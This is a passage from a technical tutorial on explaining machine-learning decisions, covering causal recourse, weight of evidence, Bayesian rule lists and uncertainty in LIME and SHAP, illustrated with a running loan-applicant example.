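minimize cost(a) subject to f(x_CF(a)) ≥ 0.5

An action a sets one or more features by intervention, and x_CF(a) denotes the features the person would then have. An action's side effects can also help. For example, a degree could help B by leading to a job, but the nearest counterfactual would never include a degree because the formula doesn't use that feature.

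Calculating x_CF(a) takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** use the person's actual features to update the distribution of the background variables.
2. **Action:** replace the equations of the features that the action sets with their new values.
3. **Prediction:** run the changed equations with the updated background variables.

For B, the background variable is the employment type from the previous section. Abduction rules out the types who would have a job without a degree, because B has neither. The action step gives B a degree. In the prediction step, B gets a job and scores 0.8 with the probability calculated in that section, which is between 8/9 and 1. Otherwise, B still scores 0.2.

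| B's action | Probability of approval | True repayment probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.15 |
| Get a job | 1 | 0.35 |
| Get a degree | 8/9 to 1 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Get both | 1 | 0.85 |

A job would raise B's score from 0.2 to 0.8, but B's chance of repaying only from 0.15 to 0.35, because the job input is partly a proxy for a degree, which B would still lack. B would get the loan and probably default. A degree is slightly less certain to change the decision, but B would then probably repay. The nearest counterfactual is to get a job, which would raise B's score more than a degree would but improve B's chance of repaying much less.

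### Why data cannot guarantee that advice will work

Neither records nor experiments can narrow B's range of 8/9 to 1. In other cases, they cannot even show whether an action would succeed or fail. Karimi and colleagues prove this with two SCMs that share three features and a background number u, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K:

- x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- x₂ is 0 if x₁ is 0. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
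- If x₁ and x₂ differ, x₃ copies x₂ when u is 0 and copies x₁ otherwise.
- If x₁ and x₂ are equal, x₃ is u in the first SCM and K − u in the second.

Since u and K − u have the same distribution, no records or experiments can distinguish the two SCMs. A person with the values (1, 0, 0) must have u = 0, because x₁ and x₂ differ and x₃ has copied x₂. If this person sets x₁ to 0, x₂ stays at 0, so the two become equal and x₃ becomes 0 in the first SCM and K in the second. If a lender approves only people with a high x₃, this action gets the person approved in the second SCM but not in the first.

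Karimi and colleagues conclude that, in general, only someone who knows the true equations can guarantee recourse, unless the action affects no other features. B's getting a job is an exception because nothing else in the application depends on it. Even the true equations may not be enough. For example, a person with the values (1, 0, 1) could have any u above 0, so the new x₃ would remain uncertain in both SCMs.

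The result rules out certainty, but useful probabilities are still possible. For B, the chance is at least 8/9 in every SCM that fits the loan graph and the records.

### Averaging over possible equations

Karimi and colleagues' first solution is Bayesian. They assume that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise:

xᵣ = fᵣ(causes of xᵣ) + uᵣ

Each function gets a Gaussian-process prior, a probability distribution over whole functions that typically favors smooth ones. Training data turn it into a posterior. A person's noise is the gap between their actual feature and the function's value, so it is uncertain too. Combining both uncertainties gives a distribution for each feature that the action would affect. The software samples from these distributions, working from causes to effects, and runs the classifier on every sample. It then looks for the cheapest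 action that satisfies

average score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

A larger γ makes the advice more cautious and usually harder to follow. The condition constrains the score directly and the chance of approval only indirectly. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of a score below 0.5 is at most 1 / (1 + γ²), or 20% when γ is 2, provided the estimated distribution is right.

The rule can be too cautious. If no one loses a job by getting a degree, a degree gives B an average score of 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The degree then passes the rule with γ = 1 but fails with γ = 2, even though it gives B an 8/9 chance of approval.

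The second solution makes no assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action among people who share the applicant's values for every feature the action cannot affect. Ordinary records are enough to identify this average if the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes. In B's case, a degree could affect employment, the only other feature, so the comparison group is the whole population. If everyone had a degree, 90% would have a job, and the estimated chance of approval is 0.9. The calculation doesn't use the fact that B currently has no job.

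Karimi and colleagues tested both solutions on simulated data, where they could check each recommendation against the true equations. The first three columns of numbers below come from SCMs with three features, and the last two come from a simulated loan dataset with seven features and a linear classifier. Cost is how far people had to change the features they acted on, as a percentage of each feature's range.

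| How the method models the equations | Linear: worked | Nonlinear, additive noise: worked | Non-additive noise: worked | Loans: worked | Loans: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Linear regression | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% | 15.4 |
| Kernel regression | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian processes | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Subpopulation average, with neural networks | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% | 23.7 |

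The two regression methods use a single estimate of each equation and look for the smallest change that just reaches the threshold, so a small error can lead to another rejection. The Gaussian processes avoided this in the loan data by recommending changes about 14% larger than those found with the true equations. The gap in success rates was smaller with other classifiers. With a random forest, for example, linear regression's advice worked 94% of the time. All the methods received the correct causal graph, so the results don't show how well the advice works when the graph is wrong.

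### When several graphs fit the data

The bank's records don't show whether degrees lead to jobs or jobs lead to degrees. If jobs lead to degrees, getting a degree would not bring B a job, and the bank would reject B again. Getting a job would secure approval under either graph.

*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding actions that work under every graph compatible with the data. In its mortgage example, one cannot tell from the data whether saving reduces debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both. The method fits Gaussian processes to each graph and applies the same kind of margin as Karimi and colleagues.

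As the number of graphs grows, there may be no affordable action that works under all of them. Li and colleagues therefore also allow an action to fail under a chosen share of the graphs. They tested this on simulated chains of 20 features, which are compatible with 20 graphs:

| Requirement | People who received advice, out of 1,000 | People for whom it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Works under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
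| Works under at least 80% of the graphs | 436 | 184 |

The looser rule gave advice to more people but helped fewer, because it allows an action to fail under four graphs, and one of those may be the true one. An action that works under 80% of the graphs does not have an 80% chance of success. All 436 recommendations passed a second check against the fitted models, so that check could not replace knowing the right graph.

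Relaxing the requirement helped more when people had few options. In a simulated loan study with eight possible graphs, applicants could not raise their savings directly. The strict rule found advice for 19 of 1,000 applicants. Requiring success under half the graphs found advice for 202, and more applicants succeeded. Li and colleagues assume that the true graph is among the candidates, but a hidden common cause or an error in learning the graphs could make that assumption false.

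### When circumstances change before the next application

A counterfactual keeps a person's background variables fixed, but people reapply later, when their circumstances may be different. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with an exam that students pass with a score of at least 1:

exam score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

The office-hours variable is 1 for students who attended and 0 for those who did not. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A student who skipped office hours scored 0. Under the same circumstances, attending would have raised the score to 1, so the student would certainly have passed. At the second attempt, however, only ability is sure to be the same. If stress and sleep take new random values, the student's expected score is still 1, but the actual score may be higher or lower, and the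 chance of passing is one half.

To calculate such probabilities from ordinary records, Plečko and colleagues assume that the lasting part of a person's background stays the same and that the rest comes from the same distribution as before. They call this post-recourse stability. The assumption would be wrong if students did better the second time just from practice.

Even with this assumption, records of one application per person don't show how closely people's old results predict their new ones. The method represents this link with a number, τ. When τ is 1, people keep the same rank relative to others in their situation, and when it is 0, their old rank provides no information about the new one. The analyst tries several values and reports how the chance of approval changes. For B and the degree, the choice of τ barely matters, since the chance is 8/9 when τ is 1 and 0.9 when τ is 0.

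A lender that records the same people before and after they act can estimate τ and test whether this model of the link fits. With enough of these data, it can also predict the results of an action without assuming stability. Plečko and colleagues tested this on simulated applicants modeled on a real home-equity credit dataset. When they violated stability by making people's ranks improve after they acted, the test usually detected the violation from 500 before-and-after pairs. In that case, predictions learned directly from the pairs were closer to the truth than predictions that assumed stability. The data cover only rejected applicants, since only they need recourse. The method also requires that an applicant's decision to follow the advice depend only on recorded features.

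### Aiming at the outcome instead of the decision

The methods described so far all look for changes that would get a person the model's approval. König and colleagues' improvement-focused recourse instead looks for changes that would improve the real outcome. They describe a hospital that admits visitors without a test only if a model predicts a low risk of COVID. A visitor could change the prediction by taking cough drops to hide a symptom, but this wouldn't cure an infection, whereas getting vaccinated would lower the actual risk.

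Their method finds the cheapest action for which

P(good outcome after the action | do(action), what is known about the person) ≥ p

where p is a chosen probability. If B wants at least an 80% chance of repaying, a job alone fails with 35%, while a degree passes with 83% to 85%. As in Karimi and colleagues' work, there is an individual version, which needs the full SCM, and a version for groups of similar people, which needs only the graph and no hidden common causes.

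An action that improves the outcome should also lead to approval if the model is accurate. Suppose the person's average score after the action equals p, the true probability of a good outcome. Scores above the approval threshold t can be at most 1, and the others at most t. If q is the probability of approval, then p ≤ q + (1 − q)t, which gives

q ≥ (p − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.5, a 95% chance of a good outcome guarantees at least a 90% chance of approval. For the group version, König and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor meets the condition on the average score if the action changes only causes of the outcome, there are no hidden common causes, and the training data cover the new feature values.

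The bank's formula violates this condition because it omits the degree. A model that used both features correctly would reject B after B found a job but approve B after B earned a degree.

König and colleagues compared their method, improvement-focused recourse, with nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse on four simulated datasets. In one, a model predicted programming skill from causes, such as a degree, and from signs of skill, such as activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other two methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, and almost nobody's skill improved. Improvement-focused recourse recommended a degree or work experience. Its advice also continued to work when a different model, trained on the same data and about equally accurate, made the decision, while the other methods' advice usually didn't.

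These tests assumed correct causal knowledge. Improving also takes more effort than changing a profile, so a person who wants one approval from one fixed model may reasonably prefer advice on changing the profile. König and colleagues accept that gaming a model can be justified when its task is morally questionable.

### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. Suppose every applicant the bank rejects gets a job and reapplies. Nine in ten of them have no degree, so their average repayment rate is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.4, compared with 0.8 for the original job holders. The bank then retrains its job-only model, and two-thirds of the training records come from these reapplicants. The repayment rate among job holders is now 48%, just below the threshold, so the new model rejects everyone with a job, including applicant A.

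König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study when advice remains valid after retraining. They prove that if there are no hidden common causes and the retrained model is the best possible one, only two things can invalidate it:

- the advice tells people to change effects of the outcome, such as GitHub activity;
- the original decision or the advice depends on such effects.

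The bank's failure has a different origin. Its model leaves out the degree, which influences both jobs and repayment and so becomes a hidden common cause. If the bank retrained the model on both job and degree, someone who followed the advice to get a degree would score at least 0.65.

Even advice to change only causes can fail for the second reason. In one of their examples, a company rejects applicants who have neither a degree nor any GitHub activity. Only people with little autonomy, an unrecorded cause of skill, lack both. If these applicants then earn degrees, the average skill of degree holders falls. Once reapplicants make up 20% of the data, the retrained model rejects people with a degree and GitHub activity.

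Improvement-focused advice provably avoids this problem if the unrecorded influences on the outcome and on its effects take new values with each application. The same is true if those influences stay fixed and combine with the recorded causes in certain simple ways, such as by addition.

In an experiment based on college admissions data, acceptance rates fell by nearly 80 percentage points after retraining for people who had followed the other two methods. They stayed the same in all settings tested for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse. The team deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows that the other methods can fail badly but doesn't measure how often they do.

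Another approach is to design the model and the advice together. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for a stable model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained after people have responded to it. They fit a linear model, use a known causal graph to calculate how people's features and true outcomes would change in response, then refit the model and repeat the process.

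They prove that this process converges if people don't respond too strongly to the advice. The proven limit is extremely conservative, covering responses only up to a strength of about 10⁻⁸ on their two credit datasets. In practice, the process converged at every strength tested on the Taiwanese credit data, but failed to converge at strengths of 5 and above on the simulated loans. A variant that adjusts the model in small steps made steady progress on both. Once the model is stable, retraining doesn't make the advice out of date, but the model can still reward some gaming.

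### Guarantees and assumptions

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | The current model accepts this exact input | Access to the model |
| Causal recourse with known equations | The action leads to approval by the current model | The true SCM, background variables that the data reveal exactly, and unchanged circumstances |
| Gaussian-process recourse | The expected score clears the threshold by a chosen margin | The right graph, no hidden common causes, additive normal noise and a suitable prior |
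| Subpopulation recourse | The same, on average for similar people | The right graph, no hidden common causes and accurate estimates |
| Recourse under several graphs | The action passes under all the graphs or a chosen share | The true graph among the candidates, no hidden common causes and accurate fits |
| Recourse under changing circumstances | A probability of approval for each value of τ | The right graph, no hidden common causes, post-recourse stability and a suitable model of how old and new results relate |
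| Improvement-focused recourse | At least a chosen probability of a good outcome | The true SCM, or the right graph and no hidden common causes |
| Stable model | Retraining gives the same model again | A linear model, a known graph and weak enough responses to the advice |

König and colleagues suggest giving applicants the probability together with the group it describes. For example, a hospital might tell a visitor that, among people with the same zip code, getting vaccinated leads to admission with at least a stated probability. The bank could tell applicant B that about nine in ten people would have a steady job if they had a degree, and that its current model approves everyone with a steady job.

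## Weight of evidence and models built from Bayes' rule

Applicant A's score of 0.8 can also express the belief that A has an 80% chance of repaying. Without the application, the best estimate would be the average of 50%. A Bayesian explanation shows how much each feature contributes to the change in belief from 50% to 80%.

### From prior to posterior

Let h be the hypothesis that A repays, h′ the hypothesis that A defaults, and e the evidence in the application. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis:

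P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h′ | e) = P(e | h′) × P(h′) / P(e)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(e), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = ln [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

The left side is the posterior log-odds. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, and the second is the weight of evidence. The weight is positive when the evidence is more probable if A repays than if A defaults.

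For A, the prior log-odds are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 and the posterior log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so the application as a whole has a weight of 1.39. According to the model, an application like A's is four times as common among people who repay as among people who default.

The weight doesn't depend on the prior. Suppose a recession cut the overall repayment rate to 20% but left the typical repayer and defaulter unchanged. The prior log-odds would be −1.39, and A's application would still add 1.39, bringing the belief to 50%.

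Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned the weight of evidence, an old statistical measure, into a method for explaining classifiers. They cite a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that, up to a constant factor, only the weight of evidence meets three conditions: it depends only on the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, it determines the posterior once the prior is known, and it adds up over separate pieces of evidence. Like Shapley's axioms, these conditions determine the formula but not the probabilities used in it.

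### Splitting the weight between features

By the chain rule of probability, P(degree, job | h) = P(degree | h) × P(job | degree, h). The total weight is therefore the weight of the first feature plus the weight of the second given the first. For applicant A, the two possible orders give different splits:

| Evidence | Probability if A repays | Probability if A defaults | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
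| Degree | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.05 |
| Job, once the degree is known | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Job | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Degree, once the job is known | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The weights add up to 1.39 in either order. The degree is evidence of a job, so it has a large weight when it comes first. Once the job is known, the degree can't change the score, so its weight is 0.

The order of the features can change their weights, and even a weight's sign, unless the features are independent given each hypothesis. For the patient with a glucose reading of 135 after a large breakfast, the reading has a weight of +1.2 in favor of diabetes if the doctor sees it first. If the doctor already knows about the breakfast, the weight is −4.0, because the breakfast explains the high reading and a patient with diabetes would have had an even higher one.

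Averaging over both orders gives 0.52 for A's degree and 0.86 for A's job. These are Shapley values in which v(S) is the log-odds of repayment given the features in S. Conditional Shapley values of the model's log-odds differ slightly (0.55 and 0.83) because they average the log-odds of individual applicants instead of taking the log-odds of their average score. Using only the order that puts the degree first gives asymmetric Shapley values.

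Averaging removes the need to choose an order, but the average doesn't describe what anyone would learn at any step. If a loan officer reads about the degree and then the job, their estimate moves from 50% to 74% and then to 80%. When information has a natural order, as symptoms usually come before test results, the weights in that order seem more useful than the average.

### Estimating the probability of the features

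The method needs the probability of the features under each hypothesis. Most models calculate the reverse, the probability of each hypothesis given the features. One exception is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the separate probabilities of the features within each class. Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, used such a classifier to diagnose breast tumors and could calculate the exact weights from it. In one case, the prior and the tumor's radius and area counted slightly against cancer, but its concavity and compactness counted strongly for it.

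For other models, the 2021 method fits a second model that estimates how common the features are within each class the original model predicts. If there are too many features to model jointly, it assumes they are independent given the class. For applicant A, this assumption would count much of the same evidence twice. It would add 1.05 for the degree to 1.39 for the job, giving a 92% chance of repayment instead of 80%.

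An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the prior log-odds and the weights add up to the model's actual log-odds. Passing the check doesn't show that the individual weights are right, since errors in two weights can cancel.

The weights also depend on the hypothesis. If the analyst used actual repayment records instead of the model's scores, A's degree would get a weight of 1.59 and the job 0.15, but these would describe repayment rather than the model's behavior. If the hypothesis were "the bank approves A", the job's weight would be infinite, because no rejected applicant has a job.

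Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that their estimates improved with more data and got worse with more features. Both the model they explained and the one they fitted to it were naive Bayes classifiers, so the test did not measure the errors that arise when the independence assumption is wrong. They also say that the method is of limited use on images because the probability of an image is hard to estimate.

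### Design principles and a first user study

The 2021 paper starts from research on how people explain things to each other, and proposes that an explanation should:

- be contrastive, showing why the model predicted one outcome instead of another;
- be exhaustive, showing why the model ruled out every alternative;
- consist of simple parts;
- use quantities that people can easily understand;
- include only the most relevant facts.

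When there are many classes, the method rules them out in stages to meet the first three principles. For a diagnosis of flu, it might first give the evidence for a viral disease over a bacterial one, then the evidence for flu over other viral diseases. If each stage removes about half the remaining classes, a thousand classes take about ten stages.

For the last principle, the paper repeats Good's suggestion of showing only weights above 2 or below −2. Applicant A's explanation would then be blank, whichever feature came first. The tutorial for the user study labels weights below 1.15 "not worth mentioning" and those from 1.15 to 2.3 "substantial". If A's degree comes first, each feature's weight is below 1.15, but their combined weight is in the "substantial" range.

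In the study, ten machine-learning practitioners used weights of evidence to explain how a model sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most participants ignored them or used them incorrectly. Seven accurately explained why the model had ruled out certain categories. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The paper cites evidence that people's confidence naturally follows log-odds, but these practitioners rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 out of 7 on average. No participant used another method for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether weights of evidence work better than Shapley values.

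*Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) applied the measure to programs that infer someone's goal from their actions. The explanations point to the observed action with the highest weight. In over 73% of puzzle-game scenarios, they matched the explanations people gave.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A system can also use weights of evidence to show a person the evidence for and against each option and let them decide, without recommending one. Tim Miller argued for this approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023).

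*From Evidence to Decision* (2024), by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, reports a test in which 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction with its evidence. A second group saw the same kind of evidence without being told which price range it supported. A third group saw the weight of evidence for and against each of the three ranges.

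| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the squared error of people's stated probabilities. The third group had significantly better scores than the other two and took about as long. However, the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, so anyone who always followed the model would be wrong half the time. If the agreement rates stayed the same with other models, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right range, people would make more correct decisions with a recommendation when the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

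In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices. For one house, all the evidence favored a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. The price was actually high. Everyone in the group that saw the evidence for every option chose medium, so showing all the evidence does not help when it is misleading.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from offering people evidence for and against. The 375 participants estimated whether four individuals earned more than the median income. Those who could open lists of evidence had an average Brier score of 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without any help and 0.17 for people who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not significant. The evidence came from SHAP values, not weights of evidence, although the two are closely related for the logistic regression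 in the study. Only 63% of the people who had to click to see the evidence opened it for all four individuals.

Accuracy may not reveal every effect of a recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those without any AI help. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. But people without AI help were very cautious about saying yes, so lowering the threshold may also have helped people find themes they would have missed.

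The same approach can work for images if the evidence consists of recognizable concepts instead of pixels. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that weighs such concepts for and against each diagnosis of a skin lesion. A supplement to the team's user study, *Domain 2*, lists seven concepts, including whitish veils, irregular dots and hair. Hair has no obvious bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, so any weight it gets may reflect which patients appear in the training images.

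### Testing LIME and SHAP

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, use the measure to test other explanation methods. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random samples, so repeated runs can select different features. The hypothesis is that a particular set of features is the relevant one:

1. Run the explanation method many times on the same input.
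2. Record which features each run ranks highest.
3. Treat the share of runs that select exactly the hypothesized set as its posterior probability.
4. Use 1/2^k as the prior probability of a set of k features, and subtract the prior log-odds from the posterior log-odds.

A set of two features has a prior of 1/4. If 45 of 50 runs select it, the posterior is 0.9 and the weight is ln 9 − ln(1/3) = 3.3. If every run selects it, the weight is infinite.

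The hypothesized set can come from outside knowledge. For survival on the *Titanic*, Conti and colleagues chose sex and passenger class. LIME supported this choice for all 50 passengers tested, and did so in every run for 27 of them. SHAP's result for each passenger was the same in every run, and it selected the two features for 23 passengers but not for the other 27. SHAP could still be right about those 27, because another feature, such as age, may have mattered more for them.

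Without outside knowledge, the set can come from the average of the runs, and the weight then measures stability. Conti and colleagues prove that the weight goes to infinity as the variation between runs goes to zero, assuming that the attributions vary independently. On four datasets, with 50 cases each, SHAP's runs all agreed in 25 to 50 cases per dataset, compared with 0 to 11 for LIME.

An explanation method that always gave the same wrong answer would also get an infinite weight. The "posterior" is the share of runs that agree, not the probability that the features matter. This share counts only exact matches, while the prior allows any set that includes the chosen features. The result is therefore a useful score but not a strict application of Bayes' rule.

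### Bayesian rule lists

Some models need no separate explanation because they give a short reason for each prediction. A rule list is a series of "if … then … else if" statements, and the first one that applies to a case gives the prediction. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayesian rule lists, which put a posterior distribution over possible lists.

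Their method first collects conditions that apply to enough of the training cases. The prior favors short lists and rules with few conditions, and Bayes' rule gives

P(list | data) ∝ P(data | list) × P(list)

There are too many possible lists to check them all, so an algorithm samples from the posterior by repeatedly adding, removing or moving a rule. To get a single readable list, it picks the most probable of the sampled lists with about average length and complexity.

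Each rule's probability also has a distribution, which starts out uniform. If a rule covers 100 applicants of whom 80 repaid, the estimate is (80 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 79%, with a 95% credible interval of about 71% to 87%.

Letham and colleagues applied the method to 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Within a year, 14% had a stroke. The algorithm could choose from over 4,000 medications and conditions, along with age and sex, and produced this list:

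| First rule that applies | Risk of stroke | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
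| Age 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| None of these | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Each rule's risk applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covers. A patient with a mini-stroke has a risk of 23.8% only if they have no cerebrovascular disorder, so the full explanation includes the earlier rules that didn't apply.

The lists had an average AUC of 0.756. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above one who didn't. CHADS₂, a score doctors used at the time, reached 0.721, and a random forest reached 0.774. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUC to 0.775, but Letham and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged model is no longer interpretable. They suggest predicting with the average and showing a few lists as examples. Those lists would only approximate the reasons for the prediction, which is the problem rule lists were meant to avoid.

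*Falling Rule Lists* (2014) also requires the risk to fall from each rule to the next, so that the people at highest risk come first. The stroke list breaks this order twice. *Interpretable Machine Learning Classifiers for Brain Tumour Survival Prediction* (2021) is a later medical application of Bayesian rule lists.

### Explanations in Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values. The loan graph becomes a Bayesian network once it has the true probabilities of degrees, jobs and repayment.

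In such a network, the features themselves can be the hypotheses. Suppose a borrower has defaulted and the bank has lost the rest of the file. The default is now the evidence, and the bank wants to know what explains it:

| Possible explanation | Probability given the default | Bayes factor | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 0.83 | 4.88 | 1.59 |
| No job | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.39 |
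| No degree and no job | 0.765 | 3.98 | 1.38 |

The most probable explanation is the most likely combination of values for all the unknown variables, which here is "no degree and no job". In a large network, this explanation would include many variables that have nothing to do with the default, and even the most likely combination could be very improbable. Probability alone can't determine which variables to leave out, because removing a condition never makes a statement less probable.

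The most relevant explanation can leave variables out. It is the set of values x with the highest generalized Bayes factor,

P(evidence | x) / P(evidence | not x)

whose logarithm is the weight of evidence for x. Here it is "no degree". Adding "no job" lowers the factor, because "not x" then includes people with a job but no degree, 65% of whom default.

Neither kind of explanation is necessarily causal, because a network in which jobs led to degrees could have the same probabilities and would then give the same explanations.

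### What a posterior justifies

A posterior is the belief someone should hold if the prior and the model are right, and calculating it correctly doesn't show that they are. In simulations, Letham and colleagues generated data from a rule list and found that the posterior concentrated on that list as the data grew. But when no list is true, the posterior probabilities still add up to 1, and more data may only concentrate the posterior on the best of the wrong lists.

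The bank's model has the same kind of problem. An applicant with a job but no degree gets the same total weight as applicant A, 1.39, and the same 80% chance of repayment, but the true chance is 35%. The calculation follows Bayes' rule, but one of the probabilities in it is wrong. The model's scores imply that, among people with a job, 90% of those who repay and 90% of those who default have a degree. In the bank's records, the figures would be 96% and 68%. Comparing scores with repayment rates did not reveal that the model leaves out the degree, but checking the probabilities behind the weights would.

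## Uncertainty about the explanation itself

So far, applicant A's attributions have been exact, because the loan model has two yes-or-no inputs and a known formula. For a larger model, an attribution is an estimate, and it can be uncertain for three reasons:

- The analyst ran the model on too few inputs.
- The bank trained the model on a limited set of records, and other records would have given it different parameters.
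- The analyst had to choose a baseline, a neighborhood or a prior, and another choice would have given a different number.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) found that LIME's explanations varied with both random sampling and the analyst's choices. They trained a random forest on simulated data with eight features and six regions, with a different set of three features mattering in each region. LIME's top features varied across 100 runs on the same input. For an input in one region, LIME mostly picked the features that separate the regions. When the team drew the altered copies from a neighborhood a tenth as wide, LIME picked the three features that mattered inside the region. Larger samples would make the runs agree, but the analyst would still have to decide which neighborhood to use.

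### Too few queries

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, put a range around each LIME or SHAP score. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, run the model on altered copies of the input, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, but fit the linear model by Bayesian regression. For a copy z, whose entries are 1 for features that are on and 0 for features that are off, they assume

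f(z) = φ · z + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ² / π(z))

Here φ is the list of feature scores, π(z) is the weight of the copy and ε is an error term. Copies with a high weight have a small error variance, so they count for more. The prior centers every score on 0. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior that is normal once σ² is known:

φ ~ Normal(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWy

Z lists the copies, W their weights and y the model's outputs. Because σ² is unknown too, the software draws σ² and the scores from their posterior and reports the range that contains 95% of the draws for each score. The center φ̂ equals the regression estimate in LIME or KernelSHAP when the copies and weights are the same, so the Bayesian versions add intervals without changing the scores.

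The error term measures how badly a linear explanation fits. It doesn't represent randomness in the model, which always returns the same output for the same input. Suppose the bank approved anyone with a degree or a job. Among the four possible copies of A's application, the decision is 0 when both features are off and 1 otherwise. With equal weights, the best linear fit has a constant of 0.25 and gives each feature 0.5, so it is off by 0.25 on every copy. More queries would narrow the intervals around 0.5 but leave this misfit unchanged. A score can therefore have a narrow interval even when the explanation is poor, so it makes sense to report the error term as well.

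Slack and colleagues also derive how many more queries an analyst needs. After a first batch of S queries, the number is

G = 4s² / [ π̄ × (W / 1.96)² ] − S

for a 95% interval. Here s² is the average weighted squared error of the fit, π̄ is the average weight, and W is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end. The 4 appears because switching a feature on or off at random gives it a variance of 1/4. For the "degree or job" rule, s² is 1/16, so an interval of ±0.1 takes about 96 queries in total and one of ±0.05 takes about 384. In this tiny example, running the model once on each of the four copies would give the exact answer, but that soon becomes impractical with more features. On images of the digit 4, the estimated number ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the width.

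To test the intervals, the team computed them from 100 queries and checked how often they contained the "true" score, taken from a fit to 10,000 queries. Across 13 datasets and image classes, the 95% intervals contained it 91% to 97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88% to 98% for BayesSHAP. These rates are close to 95%, although strong priors made the intervals unreliable. Because the "true" score came from the same method with the same neighborhood, the test covers only the uncertainty from having too few queries.

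Slack and colleagues also measured how much explanations change between very similar inputs. The Bayesian versions were 53% more stable on average, though BayesSHAP showed no significant gain on German credit data. The gain probably came from focused sampling, which the Bayesian versions used in this test, since adding an interval to a score can't make it more stable. Focused sampling favors altered copies of the input whose outputs the current fit predicts least confidently. With it, explanations for images of French bulldogs settled within a couple of hundred queries, compared with over 1,000 for random copies.

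### Stronger priors and better queries

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, reduce the variation between runs by adding prior knowledge about the scores. In the simplest case, with one feature,

posterior score = [ λ / (λ + n′) ] × prior score + [ n′ / (λ + n′) ] × LIME score

where n′ is the effective number of new queries and λ is the number of queries that the prior is worth. The prior can come from explanations of similar cases, from another explanation method or from tests of the model. If the analyst has no such knowledge, BayLIME sets the prior score to 0 and estimates λ from the data.

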